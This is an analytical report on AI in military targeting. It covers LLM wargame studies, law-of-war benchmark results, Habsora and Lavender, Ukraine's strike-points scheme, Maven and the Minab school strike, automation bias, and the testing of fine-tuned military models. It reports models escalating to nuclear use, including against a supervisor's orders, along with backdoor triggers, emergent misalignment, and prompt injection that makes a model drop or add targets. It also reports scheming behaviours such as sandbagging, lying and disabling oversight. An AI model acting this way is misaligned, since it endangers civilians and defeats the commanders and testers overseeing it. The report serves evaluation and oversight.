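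In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the other side.

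GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. It would have seemed cautious if tested only in open-ended games. However, Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios may explain part of the increase.

His game also has a rule that occasionally replaces a player's choice with a more aggressive one, to imitate accidents. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Gemini reached it once, by choice. The rates of tactical use may also include accidents, since 86% of the games had at least one.

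GPT-5.2 was tested in both nuclear studies. It recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use less than a quarter of the time in response to Jensen and colleagues' single questions, but it used nuclear weapons in nearly two thirds of Payne's games. A game offers many more chances to escalate that far than a single question does, but the difference still makes it hard to treat either figure as the model's own tendency.

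### Tests against the law of war

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks closer to the work of a targeting staff. Its 136 scenarios are based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries, places and weapons removed. Nine models recommended what to do in each scenario. Military law experts wrote the marking checklists, which covered the choice of target, the use of forces and whether the plan complied with the law, for example when fighters sheltered among civilians.

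| Model | Legally compliant decisions | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Three small models | 31.0–38.5% | 0.7–1.5% |

Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of all violations, and attacks on protected sites for 27%. The large commercial models mostly got difficult proportionality judgements wrong. The small models, which can run on a laptop in the field, often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Compressing a small model to run faster made this worse, with Llama 3.2's compliance falling from 31% to 7.5%.

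Refusals had little to do with legal judgement. The large commercial models all refused scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused one from the former Soviet region, where the violence was comparable. Refusals can also inflate a compliance score. Li and colleagues appear to calculate compliance only from the scenarios a model answered, so GPT-5.4 Pro's 88.5% excludes about 25 of the 136 scenarios, and those may have been among the hardest.

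These percentages are less reliable than their decimal places make them look. Three of the models tested (GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2) also did the marking, by majority vote. The checklists limit the room for favouritism but do not remove it. The testing dates given in the preprint, January and February 2026, are also earlier than GPT-5.4's release in March, so a date or a model name is probably wrong unless the team had early access.

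The results still suggest that a model's size and version matter greatly, which is a reason not to apply Drinkall's figures to current models. They do not show how much newer models have improved, because the two tests have no model in common. Llama came last among the large models in both tests, but GPT and Gemini swapped places in the ranking.

Evidence on whether more reasoning helps is mixed. Li and colleagues report that models followed the law better when they first reasoned step by step. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of 12 models in which Xu and colleagues found that better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices. In some of the study's simulations, models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Reasoning may help a model recognise a legal rule without making it less likely to escalate.

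None of these tests used a model that a company had adapted for an army. Drinkall thinks it plausible that the risks he found would survive such training. EdgeRunner's refusal tests provide some support for this. FitzGerald and colleagues found that the company's military version of an open OpenAI model refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, compared with 97.0% for the original.

### Models beside human experts

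Drinkall's study has no human comparison, but Lamparth and colleagues (2024) made one for a broader kind of decision in *Human vs. Machine*. They had 214 national security experts play out a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, then had language models simulate the same teams. The two groups largely agreed at a high level but differed significantly in individual actions and strategic tendencies.

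Payne summarises the same study as finding the models significantly more aggressive than the humans, and both descriptions can be true. For targeting, the individual actions matter more, because two staffs can agree on a limited air campaign and still disagree about whether to bomb a power station.

The simulated teams' discussions were also poor, with what Lamparth and colleagues describe as a "farcical harmony" among the players. If an army had a model play both the planner and the critics, the critics might therefore agree with the plan without properly reviewing it.

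The experts' choices are a useful baseline, but they are not necessarily correct, since human teams make bad decisions in wargames too. The models in the study also date from 2024 or earlier.

### From a simulation to a deployed system

Simulations are useful for comparing models. If two models get the same prompts and one attacks civilians four times as often, the difference comes from the models or from chance, and more runs can rule out chance. Repeated runs also show whether a model's answers are stable, and long games show whether its behaviour gets worse over time. An army choosing between suppliers could use these results if it tested the versions and prompts it meant to use.

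A test that finds no attacks on civilians is less informative than one that finds some. If a model attacked no civilians in 30 simulations, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true rate of such attacks would still be almost 10% of simulations. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 simulations with no attacks on civilians, and the result would apply only to situations like those tested.

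Simulations also leave out errors in the underlying records, such as the outdated intelligence that officials blamed for the strike on the school in Minab. Drinkall's list labels the school correctly, but a model that would never choose "Civilian School" from it could still recommend a school that a database lists as a military compound. Conversely, a model that sometimes picks hospitals in a game might be unable to do so in a real system that removes protected sites before the model receives the list.

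Then there are the people who review the model's recommendations:

wrongful strikes = recommendations × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that reviewers miss

Suppose model A gets 40 of every 1,000 recommendations wrong. Its errors are blatant, such as a strike on a marked hospital, and reviewers miss one in 40, so one wrongful strike goes ahead. Model B gets ten wrong, but its errors are subtle misjudgements of proportionality and reviewers miss half of them, so five wrongful strikes go ahead. B would appear four times safer in a simulation but lead to five times as many wrongful strikes.

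The numbers are invented, but Li and colleagues found roughly this contrast, with small models making blatant errors and large models making subtler ones. To learn what share of errors its reviewers miss, an army would have to test them on realistic files with planted errors, giving them no more time per target than they get in a war.

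## Speed and target counts as measures of success

How long reviewers get for each target depends partly on what their commanders count. An army can easily count the targets it strikes and time how quickly its staff choose them, but it has much more trouble finding out whether the strikes hit the right people or advanced the aims of the war. A social media company has a similar problem when it wants satisfied readers but counts replies.

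### Goodhart's law and the target list

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once a government uses them to control something. He was writing about monetary policy, but Goodhart's law now applies to any measure that stops being a good guide once people have a reason to raise it. The number of targets a staff finds may be a fair proxy for its usefulness until praise or promotion depends on that number. Staff then have a reason to look for the easiest ways to increase it.

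Staff can raise the target count by lowering the cut-off, even though most of the names this adds may belong to civilians, as in the earlier example. They can also shorten the checks or add lesser targets, since a junior fighter's flat counts as much as a headquarters in a plain count.

Suppose a staff has 240 working hours a day, and each possible target takes two hours to research and four to check. The staff can process 40 a day. If 30% of the possible targets are wrong and the check catches 90% of those, the staff approves 28 correct targets and about one wrong one. If it cuts the check to one hour and catches only half the errors, it processes 80 a day and approves 56 correct targets and 12 wrong ones.

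The number of approved targets has more than doubled, from 29 to 68, and the number of wrong targets has risen tenfold. The increase in approvals comes partly from handling more files and partly from rejecting a smaller share of them. Finding an error lowers the total, so anyone judged by the total has a reason to check less carefully.

Armies had this problem long before machine learning. American commanders in Vietnam reported the number of enemy dead as a measure of progress. For *The War Managers* (1977), the retired general Douglas Kinnard surveyed generals who had served there, and 61% said the counts were often inflated.

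### Habsora and the shortage of targets

Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", is an Israeli system that points intelligence analysts to buildings and other objects that may have a military use. It addressed a shortage of targets in Gaza, where the military used to produce about 50 a year, according to Aviv Kochavi, who led it until January 2023 and gave the figure later that year. An air force striking 100 targets a day would use up ten years' worth in five days.

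Kochavi said that once the military switched the system on in the May 2021 fighting, it produced 100 targets a day, and the military attacked half of them. At that rate, the 11 days of fighting would have produced about 1,100 targets, but the Unit 8200 colonel said AI tools helped produce 200 new ones. Kochavi may have been counting the system's suggestions and the colonel only the targets that analysts accepted, or one of them may have been speaking loosely. The number of targets "produced" is not a reliable measure unless the source defines the term.

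In November 2023 Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Habsora in +972 and Local Call. An anonymous source who had worked in the military's targets division compared the work there to a factory and said there was no time to look deeply into a target, adding, "We are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate." Another source said the army marked the homes of minor Hamas members. If these accounts are right, the division was shortening checks and adding less important targets, as Goodhart's law predicts.

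Elizabeth Dwoskin reported in the Washington Post in December 2024 that senior officers had also argued among themselves over the quality of intelligence from AI, whether its recommendations got enough scrutiny, and whether the focus on technology had weakened other intelligence work. By her account, the military used up its prepared list of targets early in the Gaza war and then used Habsora to generate hundreds more.

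The IDF describes Habsora more modestly, as a tool that combines data from separate sources and suggests that an analyst focus on certain objects. It says the same rules on human checks and approval apply to Habsora as to Lavender. But in November 2023 the IDF's website had promoted Habsora as a way to produce targets at a fast pace.

The rules and the testimony could both be accurate, since an analyst's independent examination of a suggestion can take two minutes or two days. The most useful evidence would be the share of Habsora's suggestions that analysts reject and an independent check of the ones they accept. The IDF has published neither.

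### Ukraine's points for confirmed hits

Ukraine openly rewards its units for what they hit, in a scheme with a strong resemblance to a shop's loyalty programme. It works like this:

1. A unit uploads video of a strike to DELTA, the Ukrainian military's battlefield management software.
2. Specialists at Brave1, a government defence technology programme, verify the result.
3. The unit receives points, with the number depending on the type of target.
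4. It spends them on drones, ground robots and jamming equipment in an online shop called Brave1 Market.

The scheme scores people's results and does not itself choose targets. But its formula has the same form as the one X uses to rank posts:

unit's points = Σ (points for target type × verified hits on that type)

As with X, officials set the weights and can change behaviour by changing them. Paul Adams reported for the BBC in July 2025 that destroying a tank earned 40 points and damaging one earned 20. Killing a soldier was then worth six. Laichter (2026) reports in *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* that in September 2025 the defence ministry doubled the points for hitting Russian personnel because Russia was relying more on small groups of infantry.

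Suppose a drone has a 5% chance of destroying a tank and a 20% chance of killing a soldier. Before the change, the expected points per attempt were 0.05 × 40 = 2 for the tank and 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 for the soldier. Afterwards, the soldier's figure rose to 0.2 × 12 = 2.4. A crew that only wanted points would have switched from tanks to infantry, as the ministry intended.

The ministry has kept adjusting the scheme. In March 2026 it added a multiplier for new ways of using unmanned systems, and in April it made a Russian drone operator worth twice as many points as an infantryman. Since December, a short-range air defence unit has earned five times as many points for hitting a jet-powered Geran drone as for hitting an ordinary propeller-driven one. A crew with a 50% chance of hitting the propeller-driven drone can therefore expect more points from targeting the jet whenever its chance of hitting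 the jet is above 10%.

Laichter reports that units ordered $1 billion of equipment in the market's first year. Defenders argue that the ministry can set priorities centrally while each unit buys what suits its own crews. In UNN's *In Ukraine, the eBall system has been updated*, defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov says that units earn more points for destroying more targets, and that this gives them clear motivation and a fair reward. He has also said that the ministry launched the scheme to get verified data on what its forces were hitting, according to hi-tech.ua's *Aviation, air defense, and snipers will get E-points for enemy damage* (2026).

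That is a serious argument in its favour, because a video that someone outside the unit has checked is far better evidence than a commander's word or the assumption in some American and Israeli records that the dead were fighters.

Fedorov says the extra points for hitting soldiers "paid off". He reported more than 35,300 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded in March 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026). The average for 2025 was about 20,000 a month. But about 95% of drone units had joined the scheme by April, and Russian tactics were changing too, so the increase cannot all be attributed to the points.

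The ministry's figures also show hits growing much faster than casualties. In 2025 drones hit about 820,000 targets, including 240,000 soldiers killed or seriously wounded. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) gives more than 2 million hits and more than 320,000 casualties for 2026 up to 19 November. Hits per month rose about 2.8-fold and casualties about 1.5-fold. This could be because crews were chasing easy points, or because the scheme had expanded to cover more kinds of target. Averre also notes that a verified hit doesn't have to destroy anything.

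Soldiers have described units gaming the points scheme. One told the BBC that units spent too much time claiming each other's hits, and that some attacked vehicles that were already disabled to earn more points. Another saw the scheme as part of a twisted habit of turning everything into profit. The ministry also publishes rankings of units by points, which gives units a reason to compete for points beyond buying equipment with them.

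Video of a drone hitting a man in uniform may not show whether the attack was lawful. A short clip may leave out that he was surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and the law forbids attacking him in either case. However, the BBC reported that the scheme awarded ten times as many points for capturing a soldier as for killing him, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners.

The points may also affect future software. Averre reports that Avengers Labs, a platform for training AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, has about five million labelled images, most of them from DELTA. If crews film what earns points, those images will contain many of the targets the ministry values and fewer of the people and vehicles that crews decided to leave alone. This is an inference, but it would be another case of the selective-labels problem.

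Even an accurate casualty count is only a proxy for success. Fedorov said in January 2026 that Ukraine aimed to kill 50,000 Russians a month. The Kyiv Independent points out that Russia has replaced its heavy losses with new contract soldiers and still made marginal advances.

### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Two days later General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In the transcript, Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), he also says that hundreds of the targets were pre-planned, and calls the operation the culmination of months, and in some cases years, of planning against "this particular target set". The first day's total therefore measures how fast the forces could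 strike, but is weak evidence of how fast anyone chose the targets.

The pace then dropped. Central Command, which ran the campaign, counted just over 1,250 targets after 48 hours, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. Its fact sheets later gave totals of about 6,000 (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days*, 2026), more than 11,000 (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days*, 2026) and more than 13,000 by 6 April (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet*, 2026). The last column below is calculated from these totals and is approximate because most of them are minimums.

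| Period | Targets struck by the end of it | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1,000+ | 1,000 |
| Day 2 | 1,250+ | 250 |
| Days 3–13 | about 6,000 | 430 |
| Days 14–29 | 11,000+ | 310 |
| Days 30–38 | 13,000+ | 220 |

Caine said on 8 April that 4,000 of the targets were dynamic and that forces had engaged them in real time, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). Dynamic targets are those that staff have not scheduled in advance, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel. Forces engaged an average of about 105 of them a day. Fast analysis matters most for these targets because a launcher may be gone within minutes.

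News reports say that the Maven Smart System, with Claude built in, suggested and ranked targets in the campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI had helped cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The Decoder cites a Georgetown University study that found a team of 20 in the XVIII Airborne Corps, an earlier user of Maven, could do the work of 2,000 staff with the system.

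That study, Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), also describes the corps's goal of making 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour. Shared among 20 people, that leaves each person 72 seconds per decision. Decisions to dismiss a target count towards the goal as well as decisions to choose one, so a reviewer who rejects a bad target still adds to the total. But somebody still has to check afterwards whether the decisions were high-quality.

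Whether the campaign succeeded depends on how success is measured. Cooper said his forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to project power. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, concluded in June that the president had met none of his stated goals. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, wrote that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz.

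Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that commanders were using these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Target counts would be more useful if they were at least reported as a share of the total. Caine's statement that the campaign had destroyed about 80% of Iran's air defence system is more informative than the figure of 13,000 targets because it gives some idea of what was left, although outsiders can't verify the percentage.

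By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. A force that then had to keep up its daily total could do so only by hitting less important targets or striking old ones again. There is no public evidence that American commanders did this. The falling pace in March and April suggests they did not try to hold the daily figure steady, though shortages of aircraft or munitions could also explain the decline.

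### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Counts of the dead range from about 150 to 180. Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, report that Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students had died. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials who said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12.

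The highest figure, 180, is an Iranian claim in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). The article also quotes an Iranian-American journalist who said only regime sources had confirmed any of the numbers. In later reports, the Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children.

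The main explanation is an old database entry. In 2026, the American record still classed the school site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building once stood inside a Guard naval compound, but Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which Livingstone cites, found that a wall separating it from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch, according to the Los Angeles Times.

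In the latest official finding, issued in September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran said there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It said American forces had not made every feasible check on what the building was before attacking it, and that this lapse "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment.

The Pentagon had still not released its own findings by late November, according to O'Connor. CNN reported in July that the military was delaying an intelligence review of the strike, as cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Officials told the Los Angeles Times in September that the main investigation had been nearly complete for months.

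Those officials described a role for AI that goes beyond the general complaint of over-reliance. They said that staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other possible targets, and that it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing such a list used to take staff hours, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes.

If the officials are right, the software helped put the school on the first day's list, but it did not necessarily cause the error. The wrong classification came from the database, and staff working on paper could have copied it too. The officials did not say how Maven reached the recommendation, or whether Claude or any other language model contributed to it. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the account of AI's role depends on unnamed sources.

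The speed may have mattered more than the recommendation. No one from a civilian-protection team reviewed the site, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the mistake.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that simply copies current military tasks can speed up that kind of error. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. After Minab, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the underlying intelligence for inconsistencies and for reasons to rule a target out. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the feature had already caught some anomalies.

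### How much review time costs

One officer who described Lavender to +972 said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and dealt with dozens a day. He said he added nothing as a human apart from a stamp of approval. According to the testimony, the check was mainly to make sure the target was a man. It could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civil defence worker, an operative's male relative or a man with the same name as an operative. The 20-second figure is from one officer's account of the early part of the war, and the IDF says its procedures require much more.

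At that speed, one person could review 1,000 targets in 5.6 hours. At an hour each, the same reviews would take 1,000 hours, equivalent to about 42 people working 24 hours straight. The table uses eight-hour shifts.

| Time per target | Total for 1,000 targets | People needed to finish in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 21 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 125 |
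| 4 hours | 4,000 hours | 500 |

A country that can send two aircraft carriers, each with thousands of crew, has enough people to spend an hour on each target. At the campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, that would take 43 people. The Pentagon had instead cut several of its civilian-protection teams to fewer than 20 people in total.

Review before a war needs even fewer people, because it has no daily deadline. Two people dividing the work could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets in about 63 working days, or roughly three months. So the total for the first day in Iran does not prove that anyone rushed the reviews. But reviews also go out of date, as the one for Minab did. Staff could keep the long review and add a ten-minute check against a recent image shortly before the strike. At Minab, someone looking at a current image of the school might have noticed the soccer pitch in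 less time than that.

Extra reviewers help less when the target is a launcher that will be out of sight in ten minutes. They can work in parallel, but they can't shorten a phone call to confirm a report. A commander often has to choose between a short check and no strike for such targets.

### Automation bias

More time helps only if reviewers use it to look for errors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's recommendation, or to assume that nothing is wrong because the system raised no alert, despite evidence to the contrary.

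Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed both forms in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had students watch gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed about 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it noticed 97% of them. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the other instruments showed it was wrong. The first result is a fair parallel to the reported case of staff who expected Maven to flag old information.

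Wrong suggestions can mislead professionals too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group classified 80% and 20% correctly. Some of the gap could be due to harder scans, but experience clearly gave only partial protection. The West Point cadets described earlier were harder to mislead, at least in the easier rounds.

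Better software can also make its reviewers worse at catching its mistakes, because people who rarely find anything search less carefully. In a 2005 study of rare targets, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Suppose the same applies to reviewers looking for wrongly chosen targets. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and reviewers miss 16% of them, 16 get through. If an improved model gets only ten wrong but reviewers miss 30%, three get through. Errors have then fallen tenfold, but wrongful strikes have fallen only about fivefold. Extrapolating from a visual search task to the review of intelligence files is speculative, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

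In a follow-up study in 2000, Skitka and colleagues found that participants made fewer of these errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Holding a staff accountable for its total number of targets does not give it the same reason to avoid them.

### Spending the time that software saves

The best case for fast analysis is that it gives people more time to check. The IDF says that technology organises information more efficiently so that staff can focus on assessment, verification and decisions. This is plausible, because much intelligence work is finding the right documents, and an analyst who gets them sooner has more time to read them.

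Suppose an analyst spends four and a half hours gathering information for a file and half an hour checking it. Software then cuts the gathering to half an hour. The same software lets the analyst spend those five hours either on one file, with four and a half hours of checking, or on five files, with half an hour of checking each. If commanders reward the number of files completed, analysts will complete five.

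The accounts from Gaza suggest that the Israeli army used much of the time it saved to produce more targets, though its written rules also leave room for spending that time on verification. For the strikes in Iran, planners cut hours of work on the target list to minutes, and there is no public sign that they used the saved time for verification before the school was hit.

Some gains in speed involve no such choice. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the US Air Force's special operations command, said that AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence about threats to aircrews from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute. A late warning can get the crew killed, while a false one may make the pilot turn away unnecessarily, wasting fuel and perhaps the mission.

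## Retraining, testing and control of a commercial model in military use

More review time helps people catch a model's mistakes, but an army can also try to reduce how many the model makes. An army that starts with a commercial model has four main ways to do this.

| Method | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Change the cut-off | A threshold too low for the harm that errors cause | People ranked in the wrong order |
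| Fine-tune on military data | Unfamiliar words, images and places | Wrongly labelled examples, and side effects on other behaviour |
| Add rules outside the model | Known prohibitions, such as a no-strike list | Sites missing from the list |
| Build a separate model | Untraceable training data and training for consumers' approval | Scarce data and invented answers |

An army can combine these methods, but none of them by itself corrects an outdated database entry or a loose definition of a fighter.

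### Cut-offs and outside rules

Changing the cut-off is the simplest method because it requires no access to the model's parameters. It is also the easiest to undo, and officers said this happened with Lavender on days without enough targets. A strict cut-off therefore protects people only if the staff who need targets can't change it.

A chat model's written answer doesn't come with a reliable score to which staff could apply a cut-off. They could instead ask the same question three times and accept a target only if all three answers agree. Suppose the model mistakes 10% of ordinary buildings for command posts. If those errors were random, it would be wrong all three times for only 0.1% of buildings. But if it mistakes the same 8% every time, perhaps because they have large aerials on the roof, the check only lowers the error rate from 10% to about 8%.

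Rules outside the model are ordinary software that checks the model's output, for instance by deleting any recommendation that matches a no-strike list. Such a rule suits the principle of distinction better than a penalty inside the model's score, and it works even when the model is badly wrong. Staff can also test the rule separately from the model.

A rule can only use facts that somebody has recorded. A filter that relied on the outdated American entry for the school at Minab would have allowed the school as a target. A model and a no-strike list can also be wrong about the same sites. Suppose a model picks 20 protected sites by mistake and the list covers 95% of all protected sites. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the gaps in the list, the list should miss about one of the 20. But if the model's mistakes come from the same outdated records as the list, the list could miss most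 of them.

A rule that rejected any target without a recent, reviewed image would have made someone look at Minab again, but it would also delay strikes on mobile missile launchers. Proportionality is even harder to turn into a rule. Software can block a strike if the file contains no estimate of civilian harm, but a person has to judge whether the estimated harm is excessive.

### Fine-tuning and Defense Llama

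In November 2024 Scale AI, a company that labels data and adapts models, announced Defense Llama, a version of Meta's open model Llama 3. Scale said it had fine-tuned the model on military doctrine, the law of war and Pentagon policy. It offered the model only inside controlled government systems, for work such as planning operations and studying an adversary's weaknesses.

The best-known example of Defense Llama's output comes from a Scale advertisement, in which the model suggested bombs that an F-35B could use to destroy a reinforced concrete building with little damage nearby. Targeting specialists told The Intercept that the advice was worthless, partly because choosing a bomb sensibly requires knowing much more about the building and the intended effect. Scale replied that the image was not meant to represent what the model could actually do. One advertisement is little evidence of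 the model's error rate, and no independent test of Defense Llama is publicly known. But the criticism points to a real risk that fine-tuning on manuals may teach a model to write like a targeting officer without teaching it to request missing facts.

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the developers meant to keep. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on ordinary, harmless instructions. The share of dangerous requests it answered harmfully rose from 0.3% to about 16%.

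In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on eight selected questions and about 6% of the time on a broader set. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples requested the same flawed code for a computer security class.

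Neither study used targeting data or showed that training on strike plans makes a model malicious. The security class result suggests that examples with a legitimate stated purpose may do less damage. But an army can't assume that a model trained to match weapons to buildings will still summarise reports as it did before. Betley and colleagues also produced a model that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a trigger, so a test without the trigger would have missed the problem. After each round of fine-tuning, staff need to retest the tasks they did not intend to change.

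### Unit 8200 builds its own

In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was training its own language model on intercepted Palestinian calls and messages. Commercial models were trained mainly on written, standard Arabic, and the unit wanted one that worked for spoken dialects. A former intelligence technologist said in a public talk that training the model required "psychotic amounts" of data. +972 reported a total of about 100 billion words. The unit was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether it had gone into use.

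A model like this fixes the mismatch in language and keeps intelligence away from an outside company. It does not have to inherit a consumer product's tendency to please users, although the unit could introduce the same tendency by rewarding answers its own officers like.

The new training data has its own faults. A model trained to predict the next word of intercepted calls learns what people say on the phone, including jokes, boasts and rumours. It can also invent things about real people whose names appear in the calls. If analysts then fine-tune it on their past judgements, it will learn their mistakes as well. Reservists who worked for technology companies reportedly helped to build the model, so it was not entirely separate from commerce.

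### What a test has to measure

A single accuracy figure can hide a high error rate in one group. Suppose a list has 900 names from a city and 100 from a rural district, and 3% of the city names and 30% of the rural names are wrong. The overall error rate is 5.7%. A random sample of 300 names would include only about 30 from the district, and chance could move their measured error rate by 16 percentage points either way. Checking all 100 rural names would be better. The same applies to any group for which the model's error rate may differ, such as police officers, aid workers or families who have recently moved.

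Average calibration can mislead in a similar way. Developers often sort people into bands by score and calculate

calibration error = Σ (share of people in band) × |average score − actual share of fighters|

If scores are off by 0.1 percentage points for the 99% of the population who score near zero, and by 30 points for the 1% near the cut-off, the average error is about 0.4 points. That looks excellent, but the scores are badly wrong for the people the army might attack. The test therefore has to report calibration at the cut-off separately.

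Testers should measure performance against deception separately, because the enemy can choose the conditions. Suppose a detector finds 90% of trucks in the open and 40% of trucks under nets. If a fifth of the trucks in the test are under nets, the detector finds 80% overall. Once the enemy learns to cover every truck, the detector finds 40%. Testers should try to deceive the military model as an enemy would, with access to the commercial model it came from, and report the results of their most successful attacks as well as the average result.

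Chat models can also be manipulated through instructions hidden in the documents they read, as Kai Greshake and colleagues demonstrated on commercial systems in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). A captured file could contain a line telling the model to leave a certain warehouse off its list, or to add one.

Finally, the army has to test the model and its reviewers together. Airport security already uses the planted-error method suggested earlier for targeting reviewers. Software inserts fake images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage, then shows the screener whether they caught them. A targeting staff would need a separate safeguard to remove the planted targets before anyone could strike them. If reviewers miss 10 of 100 planted errors, the true miss rate is probably between about 5% and 18%.

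### Two proposals and the existing rules

The Pentagon often rates new technology on a nine-level scale that ends with a system proven in operation. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, argue that the scale suits hardware better than AI, because a model can pass a field demonstration and still fail on unfamiliar data. They would add five criteria:

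- Alignment: the system follows its commanders' goals, the law and the rules of engagement.
- Justified confidence: test results support trust in it.
- Governance: someone monitors it, answers for it and can shut it down.
- Data readiness: its training and test data match the conditions it will meet.
- Human readiness: the people using it know its limits.

These criteria cover most of the measures above in outline. Browne and Bailey want false positive and false negative rates across many scenarios, attempts to break the system, and exercises in which operators show they can use it correctly. They would give a drone model trained only on summer images a low rating for winter, which fits the poor results reported for Maven in snow. They do not ask for calibration at the cut-off, and they let users of the framework set the pass marks.

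They also accept that an army may deploy a system that only partly meets a criterion if the need is urgent, provided the army knows about the shortfall and takes steps to limit it. That is realistic, but almost every need in a war is urgent. They suggest that a 5% error rate may be more tolerable in a system that only makes recommendations than in one that controls a weapon, but this difference shrinks if reviewers approve nearly every recommendation.

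Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, address another kind of failure, which they call scheming: a model pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend and hides its aims or abilities. Their memorandum draws on work by Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming and so has an interest in more such testing. They recommend checking for eight behaviours, including deliberately poor performance in tests, lying and attempts to disable oversight. They also recommend testing whether safeguards hold if a model tries to get around them.

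A model could pass all of these tests and still mistake a school for a barracks. But a model that behaved differently when it recognised a test would make every other measurement unreliable, so the two kinds of testing complement each other. Pistillo and Stix admit that no known test can guarantee that a model will behave as intended, and they compare their own tests to a background check.

Their most useful proposal for targeting is that agencies decide what results they expect before testing, start with low-stakes tasks, and write the required results into the contract for a prototype. The company would get the larger production contract only if its model achieved those results. This would make it harder to lower the standard once commanders have come to like the product.

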